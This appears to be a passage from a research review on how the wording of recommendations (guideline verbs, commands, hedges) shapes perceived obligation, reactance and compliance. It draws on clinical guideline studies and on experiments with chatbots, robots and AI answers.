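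With about 91 raters, the standard deviation is roughly 2.1 points for "encouraged" and 2.0 for "called for", twice the distance between their means. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person who hears "called for" will perceive a stronger obligation than another who hears "encouraged" about 63% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the words were interchangeable, and it is about 98% for "required" against "suggested". An adviser who chooses between neighbouring words will therefore convey the intended difference on average, but many individual readers will not perceive it.

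### What readers say they would do

A reader can recognise that an author intends a strong obligation and still decide not to act on it. Akl and colleagues (2012), in *"Might" or "suggest"?*, looked at choices instead of ratings. They randomly assigned medical residents in Canada and the United States to one of three pairs of phrases for strong and weak recommendations:

- "we recommend" and "we suggest"
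- "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"
- "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend"

Each of the 341 residents read one strong and one weak recommendation and chose a hypothetical course of action for each. The researchers judged whether each choice suited the strength of the recommendation.

No pair of phrases was clearly best. Which one worked best depended on the strength of the recommendation and on whether it was for or against an intervention. Most residents responded to strong recommendations with actions that suited weak ones, so even "we recommend" and "clinicians should" often failed to convey the intended strength.

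The three pairs may still differ somewhat in their effects. With groups of about 114 people and success rates near 50%, a difference under about 13 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

*Evidence-informed language* surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students about four recommendations for or against a treatment, each explicitly described as strong or weak. For each one, respondents said whether they would follow it for all eligible patients, follow it only for selected patients, or only consider treatment. They then used a slider to show how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat.

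| Recommendation | Would follow it for all eligible patients | Mean number treated per 100 (standard deviation) | Felt unable to give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for treatment | 87.3% | 88.0 (13.9) | 15.9% |
| Weak, for treatment | 8.6% | 46.4 (24.7) | 25.6% |
| Weak, against treatment | 40.4% | 19.0 (22.3) | 26.3% |
| Strong, against treatment | 88.6% | 7.3 (21.3) | 16.4% |

Wording alone does not explain the difference between 88 and 46 patients. Doctors can infer from a strong recommendation that its authors are confident the benefits outweigh the harms, which is a good reason to treat more people. Every participant also saw the recommendations in the same order, with the strong positive one first, which may have sharpened the contrast with the weak one that followed.

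The survey does show that doctors intend to act differently when they know how strong a recommendation is. This makes it more striking that the residents in Akl and colleagues' study often treated strong recommendations as weak. One plausible explanation is that the usual guideline phrases convey strength less clearly than the labels "strong" and "weak". But the two studies also differed in their participants, questions and answer options, so only a direct comparison could confirm this.

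The answers about weak positive recommendations varied widely. Most physicians would have treated between 30 and 80 of every 100 eligible patients. A weak recommendation should lead to different decisions for different patients, but the question was about 100 patients at once, so those differences should largely have averaged out. Much of the variation was therefore between doctors, although some of them may have been imagining different treatments. Students answered much as physicians did, which suggests that clinical experience does little to settle what a weak recommendation means.

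Participants followed weak advice against treatment more readily than weak advice in favour of it. They would have withheld treatment from 81 of 100 patients when the advice was against it, and given it to 46 of 100 when the advice was in favour. The German guideline developers similarly rated two of five negative phrases as more binding than the corresponding positive ones. A doctor who knows nothing else about a treatment may need more persuasion to start it than to withhold it.

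Negative recommendations also caused more mistakes. The researchers excluded 85 people who said they would treat no patients and then set the slider to 100, compared with four who said they would treat everyone and then set it to zero. Some may have thought the slider measured how far they would follow the advice. A German pilot study of guideline wording noted that readers can also miss the word "nicht" (not).

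### How guideline bodies fix a vocabulary

Guideline bodies try to avoid such confusion by giving each phrase a fixed meaning. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues, 2013) defines the strength of a recommendation as how confident one can be that its desirable effects outweigh its undesirable ones. Its example of a strong recommendation is to take folate around pregnancy. Folate is cheap, has no proven adverse effects and helps to prevent serious birth defects.

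They illustrate a weak recommendation with chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. Most women would accept it, but a substantial number would decide that a small gain in survival is not worth the side effects.

A weak recommendation for a treatment implies that most informed patients would want it, so more than half of eligible patients should receive it. The average answer in the German-language survey, 46 patients in 100, was slightly too low. A doctor who would treat 30 has probably taken "weak" to mean "usually not".

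The strength of a recommendation also affects how doctors should spend their time. They should spend more of it helping patients choose according to their own values when a recommendation is weak, whereas with a strong one they can spend less time on the decision and more on whatever might prevent the patient from following the recommendation. Health authorities can turn strong recommendations into policies or performance measures, but should not judge doctors by how often they follow weak ones.

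NICE in England conveys the strength of a recommendation through verbs. NICE's *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline* tells authors to begin with a verb where possible, using direct language such as "offer" or "advise" for strong recommendations and "consider" for weak ones. Authors may use "must" only when the law imposes a duty or when ignoring the advice would have serious consequences. The guideline from Britain's National Osteoporosis Guideline Group (NOGG) follows a similar system and includes a key to its wording.

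| System | Strong recommendation | Weak recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | "We recommend", "Clinicians should", "Do" | "We suggest", "Clinicians might", "We conditionally recommend" |
| NICE | "Offer", "Advise", "Do not offer" | "Consider" |
| NOGG | "Treat", "Refer", "Offer" and other action verbs | "Consider" |

"Offer" and "consider" are both imperatives when they open a NICE recommendation, but they differ in strength because they name different actions. "Offer" requires the doctor to make a treatment available and leaves the patient free to refuse it. NICE's *Writing recommendations* prefers "offer" to "prescribe" or "give" for this reason. "Consider", taken literally, only requires the doctor to think about an option, so a doctor who considers halving a dose and decides against it has followed the recommendation.

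"Must" conveys the most obligation, and its strength is the least ambiguous. *Evidence-informed language* suggests using "must not" for strong negative recommendations to prevent harm. The usual objection to "must" is that readers may infer a legal duty where none exists. The word can also provoke anger.

*When I use a word . . . Must and should* (Aronson, 2018) gives an example of this confusion. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, reserves "you must" for an overriding duty or principle. It tells doctors they "must" report serious suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Aronson points out that such reporting is mandatory in France, Denmark and Korea but not in Britain. A reader can therefore be certain how strong "must" is but mistaken about the kind of obligation it describes.

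The regulator for British vets took the opposite view of the risk. It saw replacing "should" with "must" in its code of conduct as the key change needed to make its direction clearer, according to *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation*, a review of veterinary antibiotic guidelines. Unlike prescribing software, a professional regulator can impose the duty that "must" expresses.

### When readers don't know the code

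A fixed vocabulary works only if authors use it consistently. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations Does Not Signal the Strength* analysed 754 recommendations in 18 documents. "Should" appeared in 73.9% of them, "may" in 17.6% and "must" in 1.5%. Both "should" and "may" appeared in all five of the association's statement types: strong, moderate and conditional recommendations, clinical principles and expert opinions.

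Only 135 of the recommendations were strong, while about 557 contained "should". Even if every strong recommendation had used "should", they would have made up only about 24% of the statements with that word. Even a urologist with excellent English who took "should" as a sign of a strong recommendation would be wrong at least three times in four.

Translation creates a similar problem. Weberschock and colleagues translate "soll", the usual word for a strong recommendation in German guidelines, as "shall", and the weaker "sollte" as "should". *Flying blind?* uses "should" for the highest German grade and "ought to" for the middle one. An English reader could therefore take "should" to mean either grade.

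Readers also need to learn what these terms mean, and a short explanation may not be enough. *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* describes several rounds of interviews about how to present recommendations. Most participants understood "strong" from the start, but some took "weak" to mean "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation". Participants said they would be less likely to follow weak recommendations.

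The researchers added a sentence explaining that a weak recommendation applies to most patients but may depend on circumstances or values. This explanation did not make the meaning clearer. They then tried a filled circle for strong recommendations and a faded one for weak recommendations, but most participants thought the circles looked like bullet points or found them confusing or unnecessary. Andrews and colleagues recommend combining words with symbols, but these interviews suggest that symbols need testing too.

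They also worry that readers confuse weak recommendations with weak evidence, and suggest "conditional", "discretionary" or "qualified" as alternatives to "weak". NICE's own explanations could encourage the same mistake. Its manual for authors says that a recommendation's strength takes the quality of the evidence into account but is a different concept, but its advice to readers says that "offer" marks clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" a less certain benefit. A reader who relies on that advice might take "Consider this treatment" to mean that the research is poor, when it could be excellent and show that the benefits and harms are closely balanced.

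Everyday words can convey the strength of a claim better than specialist conventions. *Evidence-informed language* also tested ways of describing results from non-randomised studies, which provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. Some heart journals reserve "associated with" for such results, but only 48.5% of participants rated the phrase as weaker than "causes", as the editors intended. Another 42% thought the two were equally strong. By contrast, 87.3% understood that "could improve life expectancy" made a weaker claim than "causes improved life expectancy". The survey was in German, so the result may not hold for the English words.

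These findings make it risky for an AI system to borrow a guideline's vocabulary. A doctor who knows NICE's conventions can recognise "Consider halving the dose" as a weak recommendation, but a patient who reads it in a chatbot's answer has no reason to know that "consider" has a technical meaning, and might take it for politeness.

Specifying when to act may help more than choosing a better verb. *Evidence-informed language* proposes describing the patients who are most likely to benefit, since phrases such as "selected patients" did little to narrow the range of answers. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites an experiment with written cases of back pain, in which specific guidelines led doctors to order more of the appropriate nerve and muscle tests, and fewer of the inappropriate ones, than vague guidelines did. The specific guidelines gave doctors more information, so the difference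 was partly due to content, not just wording.

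## Commands, resistance and what people then do

A doctor who reads "You must halve the dose" may comply, or may resent the instruction and refuse. The main reason to expect refusal is psychological reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. The theory is about behaviour, but most experiments testing it have measured anger, attitudes and intentions, so there is much less evidence about what people then do.

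### From a threatened freedom to refusal

In reactance theory, freedoms are beliefs about how one may act, as Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. A message can threaten a freedom only if people know they have it and feel able to exercise it. A command about a dose could therefore arouse reactance in a doctor who regards the dose as her own decision, but should not in a nurse who only gives what others prescribe.

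Anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise threatens it. "You must halve the dose" suggests to the doctor that somebody else has already decided. This arouses reactance, which should be stronger the more she values the freedom to decide. She becomes irritated and starts thinking of objections to the alert, such as that the software has never seen this patient or that the blood test may be wrong.

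Reactance then motivates the doctor to restore the freedom, which she can do directly by leaving the dose alone. Researchers call it a boomerang effect when a message leads people to do the opposite of what it recommends. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by liking the discouraged option more, disparaging whoever sent the message, denying the danger or exercising a related freedom. The doctor might halve this dose and then dismiss the next five alerts, and a study that counted only her first decision would record adherence.

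Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, and they often blamed it when a message failed, without evidence that anyone had felt it. Dillard and Shen addressed this problem in 2005 with two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. They varied how threatening the messages were and asked participants how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt. Participants also wrote down their thoughts while reading, and assistants counted the negative ones about the message.

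Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: counter-argument alone, anger alone, the two as separate processes, and the two as inseparable parts of one state. The last account fitted the data best, with anger and counter-argument contributing about equally. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people supported the same account.

A message can provoke anger and negative thoughts because it has bad grammar or an ugly font, not only because it threatens the reader's freedom. Researchers therefore now ask about the threat separately, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

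### How much persuasion the anger costs

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. It reports its results as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two things are unrelated. Language that strongly threatened readers' freedom increased reactance compared with milder language (r = 0.20). Separate estimates were 0.21 for anger and 0.17 for negative thoughts. Readers who were angrier (r = −0.23) or had more negative thoughts (r = −0.18) were less persuaded.

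Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion threatening language costs by arousing reactance:

- Through anger: 0.21 × −0.23 = −0.048
- Through negative thoughts: 0.17 × −0.18 = −0.031

Adding the two products gives −0.08, but this probably counts some of the effect twice, because angry readers also tend to argue back. A reasonable range is −0.05 to −0.08. If equal numbers of people read each version and persuasion scores follow a normal curve, 52% or 53% of those who read the milder message would score above the overall median, compared with 47% or 48% of those who read the threatening one.

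The calculation assumes that the anger causes the rejection, but researchers randomly assign only the wording, not the anger. For example, smokers who enjoy smoking may get angry at an anti-smoking message they would have rejected however politely it was worded. In that case, −0.23 overstates the effect of anger. Imprecise questionnaires have the opposite effect because they usually make correlations look weaker than they are. The calculation also assumes that both correlations apply to the same kinds of reader and message.

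The estimate also covers only the loss through reactance, not the total effect of a command. Strong wording may persuade some readers by making the advice clearer or suggesting that the danger is serious, and these gains could cancel the loss.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The findings generally agreed with reactance theory but varied widely between studies. Participants' age and gender and the type of sample explained some of the variation. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak.

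Ma and colleagues also classified the features that experimenters had used to make messages threatening. Petrova lists four of them:

- "imperative expressions", such as "must" and "have to"
- absolute allegations
- exclamation points
- explicit statements that the reader has no choice

Their "imperative expressions" include deontic modals as well as grammatical imperatives. The milder messages used words such as "could" and "consider".

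Many experiments combined several of these features, so their results do not show what happens when a writer only replaces "should" with "must". Reynolds-Tylus gives "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial" as typical threatening phrases. The first is a claim about certainty and the second is an accusation, and neither is likely to appear in a dose alert. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted to it. Some features may therefore matter much more than others, but the pooled data can't show which.

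### "You must stay at home"

In March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a lockdown with the words "You must stay at home". In *You Must Stay at Home!* (2021), Krpan and Dolan tested whether commands like this backfire. They believed that no earlier research on reactance had measured how commanding language affects behaviour. Their first study found little effect of any kind, so they added more measures of reactance and intentions in two further studies.

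In Study 2, in June 2020, some participants read six recommendations about COVID-19, such as washing their hands often and keeping two metres from others. Many people were already following most of the advice, so each of these participants chose a recommendation they thought they could follow better. One group then read that they "absolutely must" follow it under every circumstance for the rest of that day and the next two days. A control group received no such message.

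Participants who received the command rated the threat to their autonomy at 4.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.6 in the control group. But they also intended more strongly to follow the recommendation, at 6.1 out of 10 compared with 5.3. Two other groups chose from recommendations about general health, such as exercising and sleeping longer, and showed the same pattern.

Study 3 added a group that received a non-commanding request. These participants read that the researchers would like to know whether they would be willing to do their best to follow the recommendation, and that they did not have to. On the third day after reading the messages, all participants were due to report how often they had followed their chosen recommendation. The analysis included 1,969 people.

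| Average rating | No request | Command | Non-commanding request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Negative thoughts (1–7) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Intention to follow the recommendation (0–10) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Reported behaviour (0–4) | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.04 |

The command produced more anger and weaker intentions than the non-commanding request, as reactance theory predicts, but stronger intentions than no request. Earlier experiments had generally compared forceful messages only with gentle ones, so they could not show whether a forceful message was better or worse than none.

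Using a statistical model, Krpan and Dolan estimated that the command would have raised intentions by about 1.5 points over no request if it had not aroused reactance. The perceived threat and anger at the message reduced this gain by about 0.9 points, leaving roughly the observed 0.6. These estimates depend on the same assumption as the multiplication above, that the threat and anger caused the weaker intentions.

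A loss of 0.9 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, two or three times the loss implied by the meta-analysis. The wording may explain the larger loss, because "absolutely must" and "under every circumstance" are stronger than most advice, and the command raised perceived threat by about one standard deviation compared with either of the other groups.

The comparison between the command and the request has a serious confound. The request ended by asking people whether they intended to follow the recommendation, while the command group only had to confirm that they had read and understood the text. People who answered yes may have rated their intentions higher shortly afterwards to be consistent with that answer. The request also told people that they were free to refuse. The difference of 0.64 points between the two groups could reflect the gentler verb, the reminder of freedom, the question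 about intentions or all three.

The results for behaviour are less clear. People who received the request reported following the recommendation slightly more often than those who received the command, by 0.21 points on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.36, p = 0.011). This difference was no longer significant after Krpan and Dolan corrected for multiple tests. It was about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for intentions. Study 3 alone is therefore weak evidence that the request worked better, and it is not evidence that the two wordings were equivalent.

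Pooling Study 3 with the first study reduced the difference in behaviour to 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.39. The first study must therefore have found a difference in the opposite direction. Together, the two studies do not show which wording changed behaviour more.

Comparing the command with no request gives clearer evidence of a gap between intentions and behaviour. The command raised intentions by 0.6 points in Study 3, yet the two groups reported nearly the same behaviour three days later. In Study 3 and the first study combined, the command group's reported behaviour was 0.04 points higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.20. Participants reported their own handwashing, and nobody observed it.

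A doctor who answers an alert acts within seconds, while the participants in the hand-washing study had to keep up a habit for several days. The doctor's intention has less time to fade, so wording that changes intentions might have more effect on prescriptions than it had on hand-washing. Irritation at the wording might also have more effect.

### What softens a command

Reynolds-Tylus reviews experiments that ended a forceful message with a reminder that people are free to choose, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." In one experiment, students who read this after a message about exercise felt less threatened than those who read a neutral ending. In another, on recycling, the reminder reduced perceived threat after a forceful message but made no difference after a mild one. A third experiment, with radio advertisements for organ donation, found no benefit.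 Its reminder was under 10 words, compared with more than 50 in the other studies, so listeners may have barely noticed it.

A similar technique for requests, known as "but you are free", reminds people that they may refuse. Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis found that it generally increases compliance. Carpenter and Pascual found that people felt less threatened by direct requests with this reminder than by plain direct requests or polite ones, and complied with them more often. Polite requests can obscure the action with softening phrases, while a direct request with the reminder still states it clearly.

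The kidney alert could use the same form: "Halve the dose. The decision is yours." The reminder is honest only if the doctor is free to decide, which is not the case if hospital policy requires the lower dose.

Offering alternatives can also reduce reactance. In a 2015 experiment by Shen, some students read a recommendation to use sunscreen regularly, while others could choose between sunscreen and protective clothing. Those with a choice felt less threatened, especially when the language was controlling. Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues found a similar benefit when they let people choose among five ways to save energy or water instead of telling them to do all five. But choosing from a list is less work than doing everything on it, so the second experiment changed how much was asked of people as well as the tone.

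For the patient with weak kidneys, an alert might offer a smaller dose or a longer gap between doses. Offering both is useful if both are medically sound. But if designers added an inferior option only to make doctors feel they had a choice, some doctors would choose it.

Forceful language may work better when people already care about the issue. Kronrod and colleagues (2012) found that assertive environmental messages were more persuasive for people who considered the problem important, while people not yet convinced responded better to suggestions. This is possibly because a command takes little freedom away from someone who already wants to act.

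Krpan and Dolan found a related pattern in Study 2. The command felt less threatening to people who thought their choices could greatly affect society, although still more threatening than no request, and it made less difference to their intentions. For people who rated these consequences lowest on the ten-point scale, the published coefficients imply intentions of 4.3 with the command and 1.9 without it. For those who rated them highest, the coefficients imply intentions of 6.9 either way, with no sign that the command put them off.

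These results need replication. Participants rated the consequences after reading the message, so the message might have influenced their ratings. Krpan and Dolan also tested many possible moderators, and of the 21 interactions that looked significant at first, only two survived correction for multiple tests, both involving this measure.

Forewarning has produced mixed results. In one experiment, telling people that a message might make them feel threatened reduced their reactance to it. A follow-up failed to replicate this, and another study found that the warning helped only when the message was mild. People who generally dislike rules and value their independence perceive more threat than others do in the same message, so some readers may resent a command and others welcome it even when the average effect is near zero.

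The main advantage of direct language is clarity. *A case for directives* (2020) argues that explicit appeals are easier to understand than implicit ones, and recommends keeping the directness while reducing the threat. A message so gentle that readers miss the recommendation will arouse little reactance, but it will also do little to change their behavior.

### Direct and polite chatbots

Some users resent a chatbot's commands, even though it cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating a large fast-food meal after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and it replied with one or two sentences generated by the language model GPT-4o.

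Each participant met one of three styles:

- The direct chatbot simply stated what the user should and should not do: "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead."
- The polite chatbot used phrases such as "Perhaps you might consider" and sometimes said that it respected the user's choice.
- The "verbal leakage" chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." It then made a softer suggestion.

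Participants tried two scenarios, one affecting mainly themselves and one affecting society. After each, they rated the message on seven-point scales and described in their own words how it had affected their plan. A researcher who did not know which chatbot they had used classified the descriptions.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
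| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no effect on the plan | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |
| Answers saying they would change the plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

The odds of participants saying they would change were about four times as high with the polite chatbot as with the direct one. A simple calculation that treats each person's two answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 8.5. If the second answer added no information, the interval would be about 1.4 to 11. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

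Some comments described a boomerang effect. One participant, advised to go to bed instead of watching television, said the message "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". Others objected to the topic, including one who said of the direct chatbot that "it had no place in pushing me to vote or not". Participants found the direct style less persuasive in societal scenarios than in personal ones.

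The direct chatbot may also have failed because it gave no reasons. Cox and colleagues instructed GPT-4o that it did not need to add reasoning, while the other two chatbots could explain their recommendations. For example, the polite one could point out that vegetables and grains "could be a healthier option". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this difference but note that participants' comments were mostly about style.

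Participants' ratings suggest that reasons may have mattered. People found the verbal leakage chatbot as threatening as the direct one, and it made them about as angry, but they rated it more persuasive. Reactance does not explain this difference, but the chatbot's freedom to give reasons might, as might the humour some participants enjoyed. An experiment in which all three chatbots gave the same reason would help separate these explanations.

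The verbal leakage messages also show that hedging does not always make advice feel gentle. They were full of "maybe" and "perhaps", but they implied that the user was making a bad choice. Readers may react more to the criticism than to the wording.

Politeness also had drawbacks. Several participants called the polite chatbot bland or scripted, others found it patronising, and one said they would probably forget its message. A single conversation cannot show whether people would stop paying attention to such a chatbot after a month, which could matter more for a daily reminder than initial irritation.

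Hashemi (2025), in *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving*, found that directness had no detectable effect on people's intention to follow a chatbot's advice (p = 0.98). Participants imagined asking a travel chatbot whether a season was suitable for visiting a destination. The chatbot either agreed with their plan or advised against it, in direct or indirect language. Participants noticed the difference in directness. Advice that agreed with their existing preference aroused less reactance and produced stronger intentions to follow it.

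The thesis gives conflicting sample sizes, but its statistical tests imply about 154 people. With 77 in each group, the experiment would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. The meta-analysis found a slightly smaller effect of threatening language on reactance (r = 0.20, or about 0.41 standard deviations). In Hashemi's data, direct language increased reactance by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.54. This result is compatible with either no effect or one of the usual size.

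The estimated difference in intentions between direct and indirect language was almost exactly zero, and an experiment of this size can rule out differences larger than about a third of a standard deviation. A traveller who asks about the weather in a particular season also has little freedom at stake, because the chatbot is answering a question instead of correcting a decision. Cox and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had already announced what they meant to do.

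In a separate experiment with 452 people, Hashemi found that formal language strengthened intentions to follow a chatbot's advice by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with informal language. Dressing the chatbot's avatar in a suit instead of a hoodie made no detectable difference to intentions. Participants saw the formal language as more respectful of their independence, and those who saw more respect reported less reactance.

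### When following the advice leads to a result

These chatbot experiments relied on what people said they would do. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) instead measured success at a task. Participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city, using directions from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Of the 155 people given a friendly version, 76% succeeded, compared with 62% of the 157 given a direct version. The odds ratio was 1.9 (interval about 1.2 to 3.1).

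Reactance is an unlikely explanation. The participants already wanted to find the embassy, so directions like "Turn left at the lake" helped them do that without taking away any freedom they valued.

Derner and colleagues suggest that the friendly tone encouraged people to keep going. Successful participants sent more messages, but people with the friendly chatbot did not send significantly more than those with the direct one. The better results more likely came from the extra help the friendly chatbot gave, and its tone may have contributed little. The researchers intended the two versions to differ only in style, but they had instructed the friendly one to repeat directions when people seemed confused and occasionally to add local tips. The direct one offered no tips or unprompted clarification.

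Derner and colleagues conclude that the friendly style significantly improved success only among women, whose odds of success were nearly three times as high with the friendly chatbot. But the difference between the effects on women and men was not itself significant (p = 0.14), so the study does not establish that women respond more strongly to friendliness.

A third group used step-by-step written directions instead of a chatbot and did better than either chatbot group. A fixed list of instructions was enough for a simple route on a visible map, and a conversation may only have added work.

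### Robots and other agents with a face

A face or body might make advice feel more like pressure from a person. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden tested this in *When artificial social agents try to persuade people* (2011). They gave people advice as text alone, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film of the robot. Participants felt more reactance with the picture or the film than with text alone. Controlling language also increased reactance, as it does in messages from people.

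Other evidence on this point conflicts. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment on dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, in which commanding language aroused more reactance in text than when it came from a robot with human-like gestures and expressions. The earlier experiment by Roubroeks and colleagues, in which a more human-like adviser increased resistance, concerned saving energy and other sustainable behaviour. Differences in the topics or the robots may explain the conflicting results.

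In *The Dominant Robot* (2010), Roubroeks and colleagues found that threatening robots cause reactance, especially when their goals conflict with the user's. People's expectations may also matter. Cox and colleagues cite research in which people who expected an assertive machine resisted its commands less.

The few results on how people behave with robots and voice assistants are mixed on whether politeness helps. In research that Cox and colleagues review, people were more likely to help a robot that asked politely than one that asked directly. In an experiment with thousands of users, adding filler words and interjections to a voice assistant's speech increased compliance. But in a study of robots as exercise coaches, people found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite one made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. That finding may not apply to a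 doctor who has already chosen a dose, because people who come to exercise may want a coach to push them, and the doctor has not asked the software to do that.

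## Hedges and expressed certainty

Hedges can make advice sound gentler, but they also give the reader evidence about whether the advice is right. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure, but halving the dose is probably right" has reason to think the advice is less likely to be correct than if she had read "Halve the dose". She may also conclude that the software is not very good.

### What a hedge should tell the reader

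How much a hedge should lower a reader's confidence in an answer depends on how much more often the speaker hedges wrong answers than right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A system that hedged at these rates and was right 80% of the time would, in 100 answers, hedge about 5 of the 20 wrong ones and 9 of the 80 right ones. A hedged answer would then have a 64% chance of being right (9 of 14), compared with 83% for an unhedged one (71 of 86). It would make sense for a reader to check the hedged answers first, but not to dismiss them, because most would still be right.

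Hedges can also affect how people judge the speaker. Persuasion researchers have studied them as one form of "powerless" language, along with hesitations such as "um" and tag questions such as "isn't it?" Hosman (1989) linked hedging to lower ratings of a speaker's authority, and Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) linked powerless language to weaker persuasion. Durik and colleagues (2008) showed that whether hedges do harm depends on the kind of hedge and on whether it applies to data or to an interpretation. A doctor, for example, may expect software to be certain about a test result but not about what to do next.

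Some hedges also persuade better than others. In marketing research described in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Oba and Berger found that "probably" was more persuasive than "possibly". They also found that first-person hedges, such as "I feel like", persuaded more than impersonal ones, such as "It feels like".

### How much a phrase changes reliance

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that began with different phrases.

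| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that.

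Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the first words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. This design isolates the effect of the wording well, but it gave participants almost no other information. Readers who can see the whole answer and the reasons for it would probably give the opening words less weight.

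People relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", more than on emphatic ones. Readers already take a plain answer as confident, so an AI system can seem sure without saying "definitely".

The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages and gave each person half the questions in English. Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. They also relied on emphatic answers 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with an average of 66% in English across all participants. Hedges are much more common in Japanese, so the result for hedged answers fits the general principle that people learn little from a hedge that speakers use all the time. But the two sets of phrases were not exact translations, so other explanations are possible.

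Readers also disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, and asked online workers to rate how confident each answer sounded from 0 to 100. Only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, about a quarter, fell within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the intended level. About two-thirds would have fallen in that range if everyone had read the phrases as the careful raters did. Not all of this scatter is real disagreement, because some workers were careless and the models' answers may not always have matched the intended level.

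### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of how hedges affect decisions. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any resources, including an internet search. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

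One of these three groups saw only unhedged answers. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether the answer was right.

| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
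|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Intention to trust the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges, and gave more correct answers. Both differences were statistically significant. The impersonal group fell between the other two on both measures and did not differ significantly from either. The evidence that first-person hedges change decisions more than impersonal ones is therefore weak. The evidence is stronger for a difference in people's intention to trust the system, which was significantly lower in the first-person group than in either of the others.

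In this setting, hedging made people less willing to use the system, but neither first-person nor impersonal hedges changed how able, well-meaning or honest they thought it was. Participants' explanations of the hedges suggest a reason for the difference between the two wordings. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

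Kim and colleagues did an exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The results, converted below into how often people followed the AI, complicate the comparison.

| Group and answer | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in the group | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 48.0% |
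| Impersonal group, plain answer | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 52.0% |

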